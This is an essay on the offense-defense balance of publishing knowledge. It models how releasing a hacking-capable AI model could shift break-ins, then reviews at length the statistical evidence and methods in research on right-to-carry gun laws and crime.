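A software maker that reads about a flaw knows what to repair, but when a model that can find flaws is released, the maker learns nothing specific until someone runs the model on its code. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and both the company and its critics defended their positions with ideas from the debate over publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against simply adopting the conclusions of computer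 security.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask what determines whether published knowledge is more useful to attackers or to defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, if they don't follow the research, or if they would need a lot of other skill and money to apply it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights is especially useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

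Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Otherwise, the benefit to them depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. For example, they can use a public tool for detecting AI-written text to check and revise their own text until it is no longer detected.

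Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the argument that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That question is better suited to writing shared rules than to forecasting what one release will do.

Publishing software flaws does well by these criteria. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publication is often good for security, at least once the maker has had time to prepare. However, the small share of repaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger suggests that quick repair is less likely when AI produces thousands of reports.

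Some defences take much longer to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Defence can be even harder in biology. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV, so knowledge of how to make a virus may never lead to a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be justified if researchers can develop an effective treatment in a reasonable time. But even a good vaccine takes time to reach people, because companies have to test and manufacture it and health workers have to give it to people one at a time, whereas a software maker can send the same patch to every user at once.

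Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it can exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, and noted that the other benefits of publication may outweigh the harm.

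Their conclusion about AI in general does not settle whether releasing a model that is good at hacking would favour attackers or defenders. Such a model finds software flaws, and patches for them spread like any other patches. If the model also gives useful help with biological viruses, its release could favour defenders in computing and attackers in biology.

### A simple model with a delay

A rough estimate needs the number of people using the model on each side, how much each of them gains, and how long defences take to reach everyone. Suppose that A attackers each carry out *a* extra break-ins a month, starting on the day of release. D defenders each prevent *d* extra break-ins a month, but only after a delay of L months. Over a period of H months:

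net effect = (A × *a* × H) − (D × *d* × (H − L))

If the delay is longer than the period, defenders prevent nothing and the second part is zero.

If a release leads 100 attackers to each commit one more break-in a month, they add 1,200 break-ins in the first year. If 1,000 defenders each prevent 0.15 break-ins a month once they start using the capability, together they prevent 150 a month. With a two-month delay before defenders start, they prevent 150 × 10 = 1,500 break-ins that year, so the release reduces break-ins by 300. With a six-month delay, they prevent only 150 × 6 = 900, so the release increases break-ins by 300. The added and prevented break-ins are equal at a delay of four months.

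So far the model assumes that the number of attackers is fixed and that a prevented break-in never happens elsewhere. The last two rows of the table relax these assumptions.

| First year after release | Break-ins added | Break-ins prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month delay | 1,200 | 1,500 | −300 |
| Six-month delay | 1,200 | 900 | +300 |
| Two-month delay, and the release attracts 50 more attackers | 1,800 | 1,500 | +300 |
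| Two-month delay, and a third of the prevented break-ins move to other victims | 1,200 | 1,000 | +200 |

Either response can reverse the sign as surely as a longer delay, and a trial on separate people would detect neither.

The net effect also depends on the period counted. Over two years, a six-month delay gives 2,400 added break-ins and 150 × 18 = 2,700 prevented, a net effect of −300. A critic who counts only the first year and a supporter who counts both years can therefore disagree about the same release even if both calculate correctly.

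Developers can shorten the delay by giving defenders the model first. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 partly to let selected security partners test the model. In the example with a six-month delay, defenders would need a two-month head start to break even over the first year. A two-week head start would reduce the net harm from 300 break-ins to 225, but only if all 1,000 defenders got early access.

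If a rival would publish the same capability six months later, holding the model back only postpones the period when attackers are ahead of defenders. Publishing now gives attackers the model for six extra months, which adds 600 break-ins, but it also starts protection six months earlier, which prevents 900. The net effect is 300 fewer break-ins, whether defenders take two months or six to catch up. Waiting for the rival would reduce harm only if defenders used the time to prepare, for example by searching their software for flaws with a closed model.

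With an engineered virus, the delay before defenses take effect may last longer than the outbreak. If it does, defenders would prevent none of the harm, however many of them had the model.

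## Estimating an effect from before and after: right-to-carry laws

Adding up the effects of attackers, defenders, delays and displaced crimes requires a number for each, and for carry laws nobody has most of them. Researchers can instead measure the total, because a state's crime rate after its law changes already reflects the robbers who gave up, the ones who armed themselves, the stolen guns and the busier police. But they still have to estimate how much crime the state would have had under the old law, and they have disagreed about that for almost thirty years.

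### Two differences and one assumption

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change in places that did not:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

*Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues, 2024) uses Ohio, which adopted a right-to-carry law in 2004, as an example. Ohio averaged 432 violent crimes per 100,000 residents a year in the 25 years before the law and 326 in the years after it, a fall of 106. In the comparison states, the average fell by 200, from 617 to 417. Ohio's fall was 94 smaller, so the estimated effect of the law is 94 extra violent crimes per 100,000 residents a year. Someone who looked only at Ohio might instead credit the law with the whole fall of 106.

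This estimate is right only if Ohio's rate would also have fallen by 200 under the old law. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can observe whether it holds. The estimate also depends on whether falls are compared in absolute or percentage terms. A fall of 200 would have taken Ohio's rate to 232, and the actual rate of 326 is about 40 percent higher than that. If Ohio's rate had instead fallen by 32 percent, as the others did, it would have reached 292, and the actual rate is only 12 percent higher than that.

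Researchers can at least check whether crime rates in the two groups moved together before the law. In an event study, they repeat the calculation for each year before and after adoption. The results for the earlier years should be close to zero, because the law did not yet exist. Ohio fails this check because its crime rate fell more slowly than the rate in the comparison states from about 1994, so Ben-Michael and colleagues advise against trusting the estimate of 94. Passing the check would not have proved the assumption, since two groups that moved together for years can still diverge later for reasons unrelated to the law.

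The method also assumes that one state's law does not affect crime in another, which is false if robbers cross the border to avoid armed victims. Finally, it assumes that people don't change their behaviour before the law takes effect.

### Rising crime and falling crime

The choice of years can reverse the result. In this invented example, the rates are crimes per 100,000 residents.

| | Before | After | Change |
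|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rising: adopting states | 500 | 550 | +10% |
| Crime rising: other states | 600 | 720 | +20% |
| Crime falling: adopting states | 500 | 450 | −10% |
| Crime falling: other states | 600 | 480 | −20% |

In the first period, crime in the adopting states would have reached 600 if it had grown by 20 percent, as it did elsewhere. It reached 550, so the law seems to have cut crime by 8 percent. In the second period, crime would have dropped to 400 if it had matched the trend elsewhere, but it dropped only to 450, so the law seems to have raised crime by 12.5 percent. But in both periods, crime in the adopting states changed half as much as it did elsewhere, which could happen even if the law had no effect.

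American crime followed a similar pattern. Crack cocaine spread through large cities in the 1980s, violence rose with it, and both receded in the 1990s. The National Academies' *Right-to-Carry Laws* notes that crime rose between 1977 and 1992 especially in large urban areas, which tended to be in states that had not adopted these laws. The laws may therefore look beneficial in a study that ends in 1992, because crack did less damage in the more rural states that had adopted them. They may look harmful in a study that covers only the later years, because crime in those states had risen less and so had less far to fall.

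### The first estimates and their critics

Lott and Mustard used a regression version of difference-in-differences on county data. Their model accounts for each county's usual level of crime, nationwide changes from year to year, and dozens of control variables, such as income, arrest rates and the population's mix of age, race and sex. They attributed any remaining change when a state adopted the law to the law. Ten states adopted such a law between 1977 and 1992. In Lott's later book, the same model estimated that after adoption murder was about 8 percent lower, rape 5 percent lower and aggravated assault 7 percent lower, while property crime was about 3 percent higher.

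Dan Black and Daniel Nagin let the effect differ from state to state and used only counties with at least 100,000 people. They found that murder fell significantly in Florida, by about 28 percent, and rose significantly in West Virginia, by 72 percent. The changes in the other eight states could have been chance. When they removed Florida, the average fall in murder shrank from 9 percent to 1 percent. Lott answered that they had left out 85 percent of the nation's counties and kept only one in West Virginia. Relying on a single county is a good reason to ignore the West Virginia estimate. But Lott's own sample was incomplete too, because his model dropped counties with no recorded murders, which have no arrest rate for murder.

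Mark Duggan questioned adjusting for the arrest rate, which is the number of arrests divided by the number of crimes. A rise in crime by itself lowers this rate, so adjusting for it can distort the law's estimated effect. When he removed all the control variables, the estimates for rape, robbery and overall violent crime changed from decreases to increases, though the increase in overall violent crime could have been due to chance.

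Ayres and Donohue allowed the law to change both the level of crime and its later trend. With the original years of data, violent crime rose by 7 percent when a state adopted the law and then fell by 2 percent a year relative to other states. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the law increased violent crime for about three and a half years and reduced it after that. In *The Latest Misfires in Support of the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, Ayres and Donohue (2003) used the best data, which they called quite imperfect, to estimate that the laws cost the country about $1 billion a year. Even this harm would be small compared with their estimate of $114 billion for the total cost of serious crime.

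Other researchers, including Carlisle Moody, obtained results consistent with Lott's. Florenz Plassmann and John Whitley did so with data up to 2000, but Ayres and Donohue then found errors in those data, and Plassmann accepted the corrections. With the corrected data, the model of a one-time change in crime no longer showed a statistically significant reduction in any type of crime.

### The committee's own regressions

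The National Academies committee reran the original model. It could not repeat Lott's work exactly because he had lost the original data and had to reconstruct them, but the reconstructed data gave similar results. The committee then used a corrected version of the data and extended it to 2000. The added years brought in 16 more adopting states and more than tripled the observations from states with the law. The table gives the estimated percentage change in crime after adoption, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

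| Years | Control variables | Violent crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1992 | Yes | −1.8 | −9.0* |
| 1977–2000 | Yes | +4.1* | −8.3* |
| 1977–1992 | No | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| 1977–2000 | No | +12.9* | −2.0 |

Adding eight more years of data changed the estimated effect on violent crime from a statistically insignificant fall to a significant rise. A model that had isolated the law's effect should have given roughly the same estimate in both periods. The committee used the models without control variables, which it did not consider correct, to show that any benefit of the laws appears only after an analyst has chosen what to adjust for.

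Lott had also used a second model, in which the law changes the yearly growth of crime instead of its level. It still showed reductions when the committee added the later years. But when the committee estimated the effect separately for each year after adoption, the large reductions appeared around the ninth year. When it counted only the first five years, the reduction in murder disappeared. A law might take nine years to work, perhaps because permits spread slowly, but much else that could affect crime also changes in that time.

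Researchers also disagreed about how precise any of these estimates were. The data cover thousands of counties, but all the counties in a state usually get the law on the same day, so they are not thousands of separate tests. For Lott's estimate of a 4.9 percent fall in violent crime, the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, was 0.98 if each county counted separately. One way of allowing for the grouping by state raised it to 2.31, and another raised it to 4.9, as large as the estimate. The committee thought the models as written did not need this adjustment. *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report* (2014), by Aneja, Donohue and Zhang, tested this with randomised data and concluded that they did. Without the adjustment, the regressions reported an effect where none existed 22 to 73 percent of the time, when the usual standard allows 5 percent.

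The committee left the question open and expected more studies of the same kind to change little unless many more states adopted or repealed right-to-carry laws. The statistician and economist Joel Horowitz went further in an appendix, *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws*. He thought any non-experimental data were unlikely to give a persuasive answer, partly because it is hard to choose the right control variables.

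### Wilson's dissent on murder

The dissenting member was James Q. Wilson, a political scientist known for his work on crime. He agreed with the committee about rape, assault and the other crimes, but thought the evidence showed that the laws reduced murder. The last column of the table helps explain why, since all four estimates are negative and the two with control variables are large and significant. Wilson argued that nearly every estimate in the literature pointed the same way. He gave little weight to models without control variables, because analysts can learn from theory and earlier research which other causes of crime they need to adjust for.

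The other members of the committee replied in the National Research Council's *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent* (2005). They accepted that most estimates of the laws' effect on murder were negative, but pointed out that several were positive and many were insignificant. They wrote that everyone agreed control variables mattered, but researchers who made reasonable choices of controls got different answers, and no statistical test could identify the right choice. They added that Wilson had not said how he would identify the correct studies. When Wilson suggested that the results might depend on the changing crime trends of the 1990s, they replied that all these models claim to adjust for such trends, so if the law's effect varied with them, the models were wrong. They allowed that he might still turn out to be right about murder.

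Wilson had noticed a real pattern, and the committee's table supports him more than its conclusion suggests. But the studies he counted mostly reused the same counties and years, so a shared flaw could have biased all of them in the same direction. The committee made this point about surveys of defensive gun use, and it applies equally here.

### How to build a synthetic control

When an adopting state was already on a different path from the average of the others, researchers can look for a mixture of states that was on the same path. They call this mixture a synthetic control. For Ohio, the procedure goes as follows:

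1. List the possible donors, the states that did not have the law and did not adopt it in the ten years after Ohio did.
2. Give each donor a weight. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 100 percent.
3. For each year before 2004, calculate the weighted average of the donors' crime rates and compare it with Ohio's rate. A computer searches for the weights that make the squared gaps as small as possible on average.
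4. Keep those weights for the years after 2004. The weighted average is now the estimate of Ohio's crime rate without the law, and the gap between it and the actual rate is the estimated effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues construct a synthetic Ohio that is about 60 percent Rhode Island, 20 percent Hawaii and 20 percent California. Suppose that in some later year these states had 300, 250 and 500 crimes per 100,000 residents. Synthetic Ohio would have a rate of 0.6 × 300 + 0.2 × 250 + 0.2 × 500 = 330. If the real Ohio had a rate of 350, the estimated effect in that year would be 20 extra crimes per 100,000 residents.

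Hawaii can stand in for part of Ohio because a mixture of states that followed Ohio's crime rate through 25 years of ups and downs probably responds to the same national forces. This argument is more convincing when the match is close and the earlier period is long, since a close match over a short period is more likely to be luck. Some states cannot be matched well. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so a state with less crime than every donor will always look better than its synthetic version.

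### Thirty-three adopting states

Aneja, Donohue and Zhang tried to avoid the crack years by using only data from 1999 to 2010. Their preferred model showed that right-to-carry laws increased murder, the reverse of what Wilson believed. Murder was the only one of the seven crimes they examined with a significant result. If the laws had no effect and the seven tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 30 percent of the time.

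Moody and Marvell (2018), in *The Impact of Right-to-Carry Laws*, criticised the choices behind these results. Donohue (2018), in *More Gun Carrying, More Violent Crime*, replied that they had made the "preposterous" claim that crack had no effect on murder. They had also recalculated the finding's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this large if the law had no effect. Their figure was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Donohue argued, rightly, that this hardly weakens the finding. But a p-value can't show that the comparison states were the right ones. Donohue recommended synthetic control as the better approach.

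He had already used it in a study that began as a working paper and appeared in a journal in 2019. *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017) used data up to 2014, which covered eleven more adopting states than the committee's data had. Between 1977 and 2014, violent crime fell by 42 percent in the states that never adopted a right-to-carry law and by only 4 percent in those that did. States differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, and adjusting only for each state's usual level and each year's national change cut the difference to about 20 percent. The paper's preferred regression, which included control variables, estimated that the laws increased violent crime by 9 percent.

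They then built a synthetic control for each of 33 states that had adopted the law between 1981 and 2007. On average, violent crime was unchanged in the first year, about 7 percent higher than in the synthetic states after five years, and about 14 percent higher after ten. Different versions of the analysis gave ten-year estimates of 13 to 15 percent. Murder and property crime also rose, but those increases could have been due to chance.

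Donohue and colleagues tested the role of chance by pretending that states had adopted the law when they had not. These placebo tests produced an average as large as the ten-year result only about 3 percent of the time. The result also held when they used Lott and Mustard's control variables, and when they removed New York and California from the donor states. Removing those two states is the most important check for the crack problem, because it shows that the result does not depend on the recovery of New York City and Los Angeles. Other large cities, such as Baltimore and Newark, remained in the donor states.

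### Texas, Wyoming and the missing Dakotas

Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, called these results fragile and most likely incorrect. They objected that the regression weights states by population, and when they weighted states equally, the effect was no longer significant. They also argued that a synthetic control ignores the major causes of crime in the years after adoption. If a donor state hires thousands of police officers in those years, its crime may fall and make the adopting state look worse. Their own synthetic controls for the 33 states showed no significant net effect on murder or violent crime.

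Donohue, Aneja and Weber replied in the same issue of the journal, in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* (2019), that nearly everyone in the field, including Moody and Marvell in earlier work, had weighted states by population. To show why, they used Moody and Marvell's own estimates of a 19.5 percent increase in violent crime in Texas and a 36 percent decrease in Wyoming. The average is a decrease of about 8 percent if the two states count equally, but an increase of about 18 percent if they are weighted by their populations of 28 million and 600,000.

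Which average is right depends partly on the question. Weighting states by population is better for estimating the effect on the typical American who lives under such a law, while equal weights suit estimating the effect in a typical state. If the model were right and the law had the same effect everywhere, both would give about the same answer. Donohue and colleagues concede that the difference probably means the model is misspecified. They prefer the weighted version because it passes the check on earlier years, while the unweighted one shows crime already falling in adopting states, relative to the others, before the laws took effect.

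Donohue and colleagues also listed coding errors. In their regressions, Moody and Marvell treated North and South Dakota as if they had never adopted a right-to-carry law, though both did so in 1985. In their synthetic controls, they dated Alabama's law to 2014 instead of 1975 and so used Alabama as a possible donor for 26 of the 33 states. Donohue and colleagues counted 57 wrong decisions about donors in all. They acknowledge that Alabama's date is debatable, but the Dakotas' date is not in dispute, since Moody and Marvell gave it correctly elsewhere in the same article.

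Synthetic Idaho matched the real state so poorly that the law's estimated effect depends on how the two are compared. In 1991, the first full year of its law, Idaho had 290 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, and Moody and Marvell's synthetic Idaho had about 500. Most of this gap existed before the law, but their method counted all of it as crime that the law had prevented. Ten years later the real rate was 243 and the synthetic rate was 324, so the law still seemed to have reduced violent crime by 25 percent. But over those ten years the synthetic rate had fallen by 35 percent and the real rate by only 16 percent. If Idaho's rate had also fallen by 35 percent, it would have been about 188. The actual rate was about 30 percent higher than that, which suggests that the law increased violent crime. With so poor a match, neither estimate deserves much trust.

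Finally, Donohue and colleagues averaged Moody and Marvell's 33 estimates, weighting them by population and leaving the coding errors in, and found a 16 percent increase in violent crime after ten years. The disagreement about the total therefore came mainly from the poor fit of the small states' synthetic versions and from how much weight those states should get, not from the coding errors.

### Early adopters, late adopters and permitless carry

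Since 2013, 29 states have gone further and let gun owners carry a concealed handgun without a permit. In *Do Right-to-Carry Concealed Weapons Laws Still Reduce Crime?* (2022), Moody and Lott defended both kinds of law. They argued that studies finding harm had compared late adopters with states that already had such laws.

This is a danger in the usual regressions. Suppose a carry law cuts crime by 5 per 100,000 residents in its first year and by a further 10 in every later year. In the year a new state adopts the law, its rate falls by 5, while the rate in a state that adopted it long ago falls by 10. A regression that uses the old adopter for comparison will produce an estimate that the new law added 5 crimes per 100,000 residents. The same error can hide harm that grows over time. Donohue's synthetic controls avoid it because a state that already has the law cannot be a donor.

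Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2023), in *Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide*, reran Moody and Lott's analysis, whose data ended in 2014. Moody and Lott's published article implied that permitless carry cut homicide by about 15 percent, but both their posted computer output and the rerun implied 10 percent. The larger problem was that the event study estimated that permitless carry had reduced homicide by about 20 percent in the years before states adopted it, which is impossible. Hardly any states had adopted it by 2014, and for most of the years after adoption the estimates came from Alaska alone.

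Bondy and colleagues then reanalyzed the same data with a newer estimator designed for laws whose effects differ between places or over time. Both kinds of law appeared to raise homicide, but the increases could have been due to chance. This removes Moody and Lott's evidence of a benefit without providing good evidence of harm.

Moody and Lott answered with data from 1970 to 2018 and newer methods of their own. According to *Study Defends Concealed Carry Laws, Challenges Previous Research*, an article on the gun-sales site GunsAmerica, they accused Bondy's group of leaving out the early adopters. Moody and Lott found lower murder rates in the long run, though the reductions were not always statistically significant. *The “More Guns, Less Crime” Hypothesis is Officially Dead*, by Hughes, the president of GVPedia, a non-profit that campaigns against gun violence, described what seems to be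 an earlier version of the same paper as finding no significant effect. The two sides' estimates for murder had therefore come closer together than their headlines suggest.

The best evidence on permitless carry comes from a more recent paper, Susan Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2026), which uses monthly police data from eleven states that adopted it between 2015 and 2019. Violent crime rose by 7 percent in the first 12 months relative to states that had not adopted it, and assaults with guns rose by 12 percent. Parker explains in *Guns in Public* that assaults without guns did not change significantly. This counts against the possibility that the adopting states were becoming more violent in general.

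Gun assaults began to rise after the legislature passed the law but before it took effect. Parker thinks gun owners started carrying more as soon as they heard about it. If so, the usual method of measuring from the start date would understate the effect. Suppose there were 100 assaults a month before the vote, 106 between the vote and the start date, and 112 afterwards. The increase is 12 percent over the level before the vote, but under 6 percent over the level just before the start date. Something else could have been driving up violence, though the timing of the early rise, just after passage, favours her explanation. The eleven states were less urban than average and she followed them for only a year, so the effect in Texas or Florida may differ.

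### What more states and more years made possible

Hughes counted 65 studies of concealed-carry laws and violent crime from 1997 to 2021. Of the 35 published in 2005 or later, 23 found that looser laws increased crime and 5 found a decrease. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 30 earlier studies, of which 3 found an increase and 13 a decrease. Most of the later studies analyse the same states, so they are not independent tests. But the shift is too large to ignore, and RAND, which reviews this literature, now gives its highest evidence rating to the conclusion that looser laws increase homicide.

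Lott and Mustard had ten adopting states and 16 years of data, mostly from years when crime was rising. Donohue, Aneja and Weber had 33 adopting states and a period that included both the rise and the fall in crime, so a state where crime merely swung less was less likely to look like a success or a failure. Event studies also exposed models that estimated an effect before the law existed. The committee had been right that more regressions on the old data would settle little. Many more states did change their laws, which the committee had set as a condition for progress.

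Almost no states are left for comparison. By 2014 only eight states had not adopted a right-to-carry law, and in 2022 the Supreme Court struck down the requirement those states had used to limit permits.

### When the whole world adopts at once

An open-weight model is available everywhere from the first day, so researchers can't measure the second half of the difference-in-differences formula, the change in places without the model. Suppose the world had 1,000 serious break-ins a month before a release and 1,300 after it. If break-ins would have grown to 1,100 anyway, the release added 200 a month. If they would have grown to 1,400, perhaps because criminals were getting better at using older models, the release prevented 100 a month. Carry-law researchers could look at other states to choose between such guesses. Synthetic control also fails here, because there are no donors to weight.

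A government could block downloads of the model within its borders, but the country still would not be a proper comparison group. Attackers elsewhere could use the model against its computers, and its software companies would benefit when foreign defenders found and fixed flaws. The comparison assumes that one place's treatment does not affect another, which is doubtful for neighbouring counties and false here.

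Studies of an AI release also can't average over many adoptions, as studies of right-to-carry laws can. Some of the 33 states adopted their laws just before a local crime wave and others just before a lull, and these accidents partly cancel out. A model is released only once, so if another strong model or a major security flaw appears in the same month, its effects are mixed with those of the release. Later releases don't solve this, because each involves a different model and happens in a world already changed by the previous one.

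It is also unclear when the effect of a release begins. The security partners who tested GLM-5.3 may have changed their behaviour before it was released. Attackers may need months to build tools around a model, and people who modify the weights keep changing what it can do.

An analyst can still extend the earlier trend in attacks and check how well the method would have predicted previous months. A poor record would be a good reason to distrust the estimate, as it was for Ohio, but accurate predictions would be little evidence that the estimate is right for a month in which something else changed too. To separate the release's effect from the effect of that other change, the analyst would need to compare groups that the release affected to different degrees, such as software that the model can attack and software that it can't.

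## What to conclude when defensible models disagree

Researchers with good comparison groups can still get conflicting answers. Schell, Morral and colleagues list seven estimates of how right-to-carry laws affect murder in *Justify your model*, ranging from a 5 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. The studies used similar or identical data, so most of the disagreement must come from their specifications (the choice of years, control variables and type of model).

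A standard meta-analysis would combine the seven estimates and give more weight to those with narrower confidence intervals. Most of the weight would go to a single study, which found no effect and had an interval from −1 to 0 percent. This procedure suits studies of separate groups of people, but these seven estimates count largely the same murders, so an interval may be narrow only because it leaves out some of the uncertainty. Researchers have tried four other approaches.

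### Averaging across models

*Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime* (Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers, 2015) estimates the effect of the laws under every combination of seven modelling choices, including which control variables to use, how the law's effect develops over time and whether it differs between places. This gave 624 models. Half of them weighted counties by population, and the paper drops these because the best of them fitted the data worse than the worst of the others.

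About half of the remaining 312 models, run on county data from 1979 to 2000, estimated that the laws raised violent crime, and about half estimated that they lowered it. Estimates of the change over the first three years ranged from a 15 percent fall to a 26 percent rise.

One modeling choice strongly influenced whether a model found that carry laws increased or decreased violent crime. A state may pass a carry law because crime is rising, so crime can affect the law as well as be affected by it. To account for this, half the models used the Republican share of the presidential vote to predict which states had the law, and made a similar correction for arrest rates. Most of these models found an increase in violent crime, while nearly all the others found a decrease. But using the vote share this way works only if it has no other connection to crime, and states that turn Republican may also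 change their policing or sentencing.

Durlauf and colleagues then combined the results by Bayesian model averaging:

1. Give each model a starting weight. They gave all the models the same one.
2. Multiply it by a measure of how well the model fits the data, which includes a penalty for complexity.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.
4. Multiply each model's estimate by its final weight and add these up.

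Suppose model A estimates a 4 percent rise in crime, model B estimates an 8 percent fall, and A fits the data nine times as well. With equal starting weights, A ends up with 90 percent of the weight and B with 10 percent, so the weighted average is a 2.8 percent rise (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8). An analyst who initially thought B was nine times as likely as A would end up with equal weights and an average estimate of a 2 percent fall.

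In the actual study, one model received 90.1 percent of the weight for violent crime and another, almost identical, received the other 9.9 percent, so averaging in effect selected one model out of 312. The weighted average estimate was a rise in violent crime of about 2 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the third. When Durlauf and colleagues changed their starting assumptions about the likely size of the coefficients in each model, different models received the most weight, and the estimates from those models were close to zero. The researchers concluded that the evidence for either an increase or a decrease was weak.

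The weights measure how well a model explains crime rates, and a model can do this well even when its estimate of the law's effect reflects some other change. The choice of model also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Weighting by population, for example, suits a question about the typical resident even if the unweighted models fit better.

### Reporting bounds

An analyst can ask how wrong a model's main assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, instead of looking for the right model. The economists Charles Manski and John Pepper did this for right-to-carry laws. They replaced the parallel-trends assumption with a weaker one, that without the law, the changes in crime in states that adopted it and states that didn't would have differed by no more than a stated amount.

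Suppose that after some states pass a law, their crime rate rises by 30 per 100,000 residents more than the rate in other states. If unmeasured trends could account for a difference of up to 20 in either direction, the law's effect lies between 30 − 20 = 10 and 30 + 20 = 50, so the law increased crime, though we don't know by how much. If the trends could account for a difference of 30 or more, we can't conclude that the law increased crime. With a limit of 40, for example, the effect lies between −10 and 70, so the law could have raised or lowered crime.

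People who disagree about the law can then argue about whether a difference of 30 is plausible. They can judge this by looking at how much the gap between the two groups changed before the law. If it never changed by more than 15 over a similar number of years, a limit of 20 seems cautious. If it once changed by 35, nobody should be confident about the sign of the law's effect.

Manski and Pepper compared Virginia, which had a right-to-carry law, with Maryland and Illinois, which did not have one at the time. They let the effect vary between crimes and between years, and their conclusions depended on how much variation they allowed.

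Bounds don't show which values inside the range are more likely, so 30 is no better supported than 11. Analysts also need to widen the bounds to account for chance. If random variation could move the measured difference by 8 either way, the range of 10 to 50 becomes 2 to 58. An analyst can still choose a small limit to reach a conclusion they favour, but readers can see the choice and repeat the subtraction with their own number.

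### Testing the methods on invented laws

Researchers can also test a method on data for which they know the right answer. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, did this with real records of gun deaths in each state from 1979 to 2014. They picked 3, 15 or 35 states at random and pretended that each had passed a law on a random date. In some simulations the law had no effect, and in others they raised or lowered the recorded deaths in those states by the equivalent of 1,000 deaths a year nationally, or about 3 percent. They created 90,000 such data sets and ran more than 100 statistical methods on them.

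When an invented law has no effect, a sound method should report a statistically significant one only 5 percent of the time.

| Method | Average rate of false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard difference-in-differences, weighted by population | 62% |
| The same, adjusted for the grouping of data by state | 20% |
| The method that performed best overall | 3% |

The standard method does badly because a state's death rate this year is usually close to last year's. Thirty-six years of data from one state contain much less information than 36 independent observations, but the method treats the years as nearly independent. The best method predicts each year's deaths partly from the year before, then checks whether deaths departed from the prediction just after the law took effect. Schell and colleagues estimate that the methods in the existing literature produce a false positive about one time in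 six.

Most methods also had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. They detected the change of 1,000 deaths a year only about 10 percent of the time, and the best method reached 50 percent under the most favourable conditions. Researchers can't fix this by collecting more data, because the records already cover every gun death in the country.

When power is this low, even significant results are misleading. With 10 percent power and a true effect of 3 percent, an estimate has to reach about 9 percent to count as significant, so every significant estimate is at least three times the size of the true effect. Some also have the wrong sign. When only three states had the law and its effect took five years to build up, 18 percent of the best method's significant results pointed in the wrong direction, compared with fewer than 1 percent when 35 states had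 it. Donohue's group had 33 states that adopted right-to-carry laws, so researchers can learn more about these laws than about most gun laws.

Unlike Durlauf, Schell and colleagues argue that analysts should use the method best suited to the data and discard estimates from worse ones instead of averaging them in. Their argument is convincing for a method that gives false positives 62 percent of the time. But they assigned laws at random in their test, which real legislatures don't do, so a method that passes could still confuse the effect of a law with the reason a state adopted it. The spread of Durlauf's estimates is a useful warning about this problem.

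The test also covered only gun deaths, so the best method for violent crime may be different. Because the method that performed best uses the years just after a law starts, getting the start date wrong by one year can produce an estimate unrelated to the one the correct date would give. Parker's finding that gun assaults rose before permitless carry took effect suggests that the right date is not always obvious.

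Because power was so low, Schell and colleagues recommend reporting the range of likely effects instead of sorting results into significant and not significant. They later did this in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), which used Bayesian methods to estimate the separate and joint effects of state gun policies on deaths from 1979 to 2019. The simulation approach also works outside firearm research. *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (Griffin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare methods for evaluating state opioid policies.

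### Grading the whole literature

RAND, where Schell's group worked, also ran a ten-year project to grade the research on gun policy. Its reviewers included only studies designed to estimate what a policy caused, so they left out simple comparisons between states with strict and loose laws. They rated the evidence separately for each combination of policy and outcome, such as background checks and suicide.

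| Rating | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No studies | No study met the inclusion rules |
| Inconclusive | Equally good studies conflict, or the only study has an uncertain result |
| Limited | At least one study without serious flaws found a significant effect |
| Moderate | At least two studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no equally good study contradicts them |
| Supportive | At least three studies found effects in the same direction in at least two independent data sets, or a rigorous experiment found one |

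The ratings compare the evidence on one gun policy with the evidence on others. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* warns that even "supportive" evidence is very limited compared with the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The ratings also don't measure the size of an effect, so a law with a small effect can receive the top rating.

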